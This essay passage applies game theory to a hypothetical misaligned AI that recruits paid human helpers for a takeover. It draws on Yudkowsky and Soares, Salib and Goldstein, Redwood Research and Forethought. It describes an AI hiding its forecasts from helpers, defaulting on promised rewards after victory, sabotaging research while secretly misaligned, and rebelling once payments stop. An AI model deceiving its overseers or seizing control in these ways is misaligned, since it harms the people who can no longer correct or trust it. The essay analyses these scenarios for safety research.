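| 5 | 0.4 | 10 | −2.9 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 13.3, more than the AI will pay | −3.3 |

A helper who thinks *p* will stay at 0.8 expects to work five stages, collect four wages and gain 4. But on average, this helper will work about three stages, collect about two wages and gain nothing. If both sides saw the table from the start, the arrangement would unravel at once, because both would know that *p* was going to fall below 0.4 and stay there.

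The AI knows what its robots can do, how its own abilities are improving and how many other people it has hired, while the helper may know about only one task. If only the AI knows that *p* is falling, it has a reason not to raise the wage to match the risk, because an unexplained raise might make the helper suspicious.

A helper who secretly worked out the table would complete two stages, collect the second wage and quit, for an expected gain of about 1. If the AI suspected this plan, it would withhold the second wage, because paying it would bring no further work. So each side does better by hiding its forecast from the other.

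A helper who quits may do little to delay the last period. If 500 people are working for the AI, one refusal barely slows the fall in *p*, and the last period still arrives for all of them at the same time. But one helper who reports the AI could stop the whole plan.

Suppose that reporting is worth 3 to the helper, counting any leniency or reward and allowing for the danger, and that the AI will need the helper until it wins, after which there will be nobody to report it to. If *p* stayed at 0.8, the helper would keep working, since the job is worth 4. If *p* falls as in the table, the helper does best to finish stage one, collect the wage if it comes, and report before stage two. If the authorities made reporting worth more than 4, the helper would do best to report before starting.

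The authorities have less reason to reward a second helper for the same information, so a helper who expects another to come forward has a reason to go first.

A helper whom the AI replaces before it wins has some protection, because they can still harm the AI by reporting it. The AI therefore has a reason to pay the last wage, although it might look for another way to keep them quiet. After the AI wins, the helper has no work to withhold and no threat to make, and the AI may be able to take back wages the helper has saved.

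### The case that a superintelligence won't pay

The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone. They consider a bargain with a young AI that people could still shut down. People would let it become a superintelligence. In return, the AI would spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future that people would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against the bargain because they expect the AI to break it.

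Yudkowsky and Soares's practical argument is the same one that made the fifth payment fail in the running example. Cooperation can survive when the parties don't know which exchange will be their last, but they reply that sometimes the end is obvious, as when one party becomes strong enough to betray the other without fear. They think European powers were in this position when they broke their treaties with Native Americans.

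They also discuss the East India Company, which offered to help Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's forces, become Bengal's ruler. The company soon ruled Bengal in effect. This is weaker evidence of a broken promise than the treaties, because the company could have helped Mir Jafar gain the title and still taken the power that made it valuable. An AI could do the same to a helper by granting the promised position in a world where that position is worthless.

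Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some rulers did reward their foreign supporters. Those rulers had human feelings about loyalty, and most still needed supporters. An AI might have neither reason to pay, so a helper can infer little from their generosity about whether the AI would.

A binding commitment wouldn't solve the problem if people couldn't check it. If Anyone Builds It compares the AI to a used-car dealer asking $8,000 for a car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should pay only if the chance that it works is at least 80 per cent. If dealers can tell which buyers know about cars, they will sell working cars to those buyers and broken ones to the rest. Helpers can't inspect the AI's reasoning, so they are like the buyers who know nothing about cars. An honest AI would lose too, because a helper who can't tell it from a dishonest one may turn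 it down.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences could solve this by jointly building a third that both trusted. The pair would hand it power in small amounts until it could enforce their deal. This is a kind of staged payment, but it depends on both sides understanding the enforcer, so a human helper couldn't safely rely on one that the AI had designed.

### Whether trade could postpone the end

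If people remained useful to a superintelligence, its last period with them might never come. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people could stay useful for much longer than many expect. They want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that AIs and people can trade instead of fighting.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, people and AIs that leave each other alone get 3,000 each. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better whatever the other side does. Salib and Goldstein add small trades that courts can enforce, each worth 3 to both sides. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

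In the paper's appendix, the two sides cooperate in a game of exactly three rounds, although according to a footnote cooperation emerges only if nobody has fixed the number of rounds in advance. Each round of trade earns 4 and a successful attack earns 10, but an attacker gives up whatever it has already earned. After two rounds of trade, it can finish with 12 by trading again or 10 by attacking, so it trades.

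Suppose instead that an attacker keeps its earlier earnings. After two rounds it has 8, and it can finish with 12 by trading or 18 by attacking, so both sides attack in round three. Because both expect this, they also attack in round two and, by the same reasoning, in round one. Each ends with the 2 that the appendix assigns to mutual attack.

This assumption also determines whether trade in the larger model can survive a known last round. If an attack wipes out the attacker's past earnings, trade can survive as long as there are at least 1,667 rounds. If the attacker keeps them, it chooses in the last round between 3 from trading and 5,000 from attacking, so trade unravels however many rounds there are. The second case seems closer to a takeover. War may destroy factories, but an AI that has already used its earnings to pursue its goals keeps that benefit, and a victor can also seize what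 the other side has saved.

If trade has no known end and attackers keep what they have earned, future trade is worth 3/(1 − *p*) in total, where *p* is the chance of another round. This exceeds 5,000 only if *p* is above 0.9994. If each round lasts a day, the chance that trade ends must stay below about 20 per cent a year. The helper's contract could work with a *p* of only 0.4 because an AI gains far less by withholding one wage than by seizing everything.

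Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of rounds needed. This is true only up to a point, because if each round is worth less than 99.94 per cent of the one before, even endless trade is worth less than 5,000.

Trust matters too, because mutual attack remains stable even when both sides would do better by trading. A side that expects 1,667 rounds of trade should start trading only if it is about 99.9 per cent sure that the other side will too. If it expects 2,000 rounds, an even chance that the other side will trade is enough. Salib and Goldstein recognise that either outcome is possible and think granting AIs rights early would help both sides settle on trade.

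Their case for a high *p* rests on *comparative advantage*, the ability to do a task while giving up less than someone else would. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work. She is better off hiring an accountant for $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

An AI might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and has too few computer chips. It could maintain its own machines better than people can, but controlling the repair robots would take chips away from finding primes, so it pays people to do the repairs. People don't need to be better than the AI at anything for this to work, so the arrangement could continue however capable the AI became.

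Their argument fails if the AI is short of something that people also need. An AI short of energy, for example, would do better to take the energy that keeps people alive. Trade in resources without labour also has a natural last period, when the AI has bought everything it wants, and both sides may see it coming.

War also destroys resources. In another of their examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 per cent of the original total from fighting. Both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more. The AI loses this reason to settle once it can win quickly, with little destruction and almost no risk.

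Salib and Goldstein offer more hope to people in general than to a particular helper. An AI might employ repair workers for a century without needing the person who set up its first robots. Its need for workers gives it a reason to pay for new work, but it would have a reason to pay an old debt only if new workers would hear of a default and refuse to work for it.

The AI's offer to a helper is itself a bad sign, because an AI that expected to gain more from peaceful trade than from taking control would have less reason to recruit people for a takeover. The sign isn't conclusive, since the AI might seek power out of fear and still want to trade with people afterwards. Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law companies would shut down or reprogram a misaligned AI. But they also accept that a contract not to attack would be worthless, because nobody could sue after a successful attack.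 A contract to reward the helpers would be worthless for the same reason.

They would also deny AIs broad privacy rights, partly because an AI could secretly develop new capabilities. A helper in a conspiracy has agreed to that kind of secrecy, and so has little chance of noticing that the last period is near.

### When people owe the AI

People who promise to pay an AI also have a last period. Redwood Research describes a company whose AI is secretly misaligned but has less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. A more capable successor will soon replace it. The company could pay the AI to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research and help make the successor safe. Once the AI has done this, the company needs nothing more from it, so the AI is in the same position as the helper after stage five.

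Redwood Research recommends paying for work as soon as people can check it. Prompt payment would also build a record of kept promises. But people may not know for years whether an AI held back its best ideas or quietly damaged a project. In these cases, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of it would stay in escrow until society was stable and people had better tools for judging the AI's past motives.

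The AI would then depend mainly on the foundation instead of the company, which would already have given up the money. It would still have to trust the people who later judged its work, as a worker on RentAHuman has to trust the client who reviews the proof. It would also be at a disadvantage in negotiations, because by default it would forget them, while the company would remember what the AI had revealed. A long wait benefits the company, since an AI that expects a payment from humans has a reason to want them to stay in control, but it fails with an AI that strongly prefers immediate rewards.

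Redwood Research compares an early AI that helps its successors to someone who betrays their besieged city in the hope of a reward from the conquering army. It says the analogy may be dubious and notes that such traitors have had mixed results. An AI's human helper is in much the same position as the traitor. The city's defenders may not be able to pay everyone who might betray them, but people might need to buy the cooperation of only one AI or a few. Rewards for human helpers who come forward could also be affordable if one report were enough to stop the plan.

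Small, regular payments can also make human promises believable. Forethought proposes training AIs to be *risk-averse*, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Its main example is an AI that values *w* dollars at 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*). This value rises quickly at first, then levels off just below 1, so controlling the universe is worth hardly more to the AI than $1,000.

Suppose this AI has an even chance of taking over, gets nothing if it fails, and sees a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it for cooperating. It will cooperate for about $394. If it values money a year from now at 10 per cent less than money today, about 10 cents a day forever is worth as much to it as that lump sum. These sums are so small that people could easily afford them and build up a long record of paying.

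That calculation depends on the wages continuing forever. Suppose the AI spends its wages as they arrive and knows that they will stop in two years. Ten cents a day is then worth only about $68, and the AI prefers to rebel. A wage of about 62 cents a day would be enough at the start, but with a year to go, the remaining wages would be worth only about $206, and the AI would do better to rebel. To prevent that, people would have to keep paying after the AI's useful work ended, as with a pension, or promise a lump sum at the end.

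This brings back the problem of the last payment on a small scale. Forethought acknowledges that an AI might doubt that people would pay it after it had helped them build fully aligned systems. But people would gain a few hundred dollars by breaking this promise, less than an AI would gain by keeping its whole winnings, and they would still want later AIs to trust them.

People can damage that trust with false offers. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that in mid-2024 ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000, and that some of these users never intended to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such false promises wrong even though they doubt that ChatGPT is conscious. An AI that has learned to expect such tricks will demand more from someone who does intend to pay.

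The proposal also fails with an AI that is nearly certain of victory, because it works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. An AI that is 99 per cent sure of winning would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that people would pay. People therefore lose the ability to buy the AI's cooperation at about the same time as its human helpers lose the ability to make it pay them.

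The calculation also shows how a risk-averse person might value a terminal reward. With one chance in a hundred of receiving 1,000, a helper who cares only about the average outcome values the promise at 10. A helper as risk-averse as the AI in the example values it at about 1, and raising the reward to a million hardly changes that. Forethought observes that risk-averse AIs would likewise care more about an offer's credibility than its size, which would make them harder for outsiders to bribe.

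### An AI that keeps its word anyway

All these calculations assume the AI has no scruples. It might have some, since language models learn from human writing, in which people often keep promises that no longer benefit them, and developers then train the models to be honest. Redwood Research thinks some misaligned AIs might be fairly nice and prefer deals partly on principle. Some current models cooperate in the final round of a game more than half the time, while others never do.

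If Anyone Builds It gives two reasons why such a scruple might not survive. First, training could produce a distorted version of it. Evolution gave people tastes that once helped them survive and reproduce, and those tastes led people to invent ice cream. An AI trained to keep deals might similarly end up wanting something that satisfies its idea of a kept promise but gives the helper nothing useful. Second, a more capable version of the AI may not feel bound by an earlier version's promise, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

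These are reasons for doubt, but they don't prove that the chance of payment is zero. An AI that is already deceiving its developers is harder to trust. But people sometimes stay loyal to their accomplices while lying to everyone else, and an AI that learned from people might too.

Even a slight wish to keep its word could be enough to make an AI pay, if the payment mattered little to it. After victory, an AI that controlled everything could give up 1,000 and barely notice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it wouldn't sacrifice even small quantities when it could simply lie. That follows if the AI has no wish to keep its word, because it would then have no reason to accept even a tiny loss. If it has a slight wish to do so, the answer depends on how much it values 1,000 by then.

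Suppose the AI would pay nine times in ten from habit alone, and the odds of payment halve for every 6 units it could keep by defaulting. It would then pay a wage of 6 about 82 per cent of the time, a debt of 60 about 1 per cent of the time, and a reward of 1,000 almost never. But if 1,000 mattered no more to the AI after victory than 6 did before, it would also pay the reward about 82 per cent of the time.

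An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would be as tempted to keep 1,000 units after victory as before, because each unit still makes more paperclips. A risk-averse AI of the kind Forethought describes would hardly miss them. But that AI would also have had little reason to gamble on a takeover if people had credibly offered it a few hundred dollars. So the AIs that would find it easiest to reward their helpers are generally the least likely to recruit any, though a risk-averse AI might still attempt a takeover if nobody made it such an offer or if it was almost sure to win.
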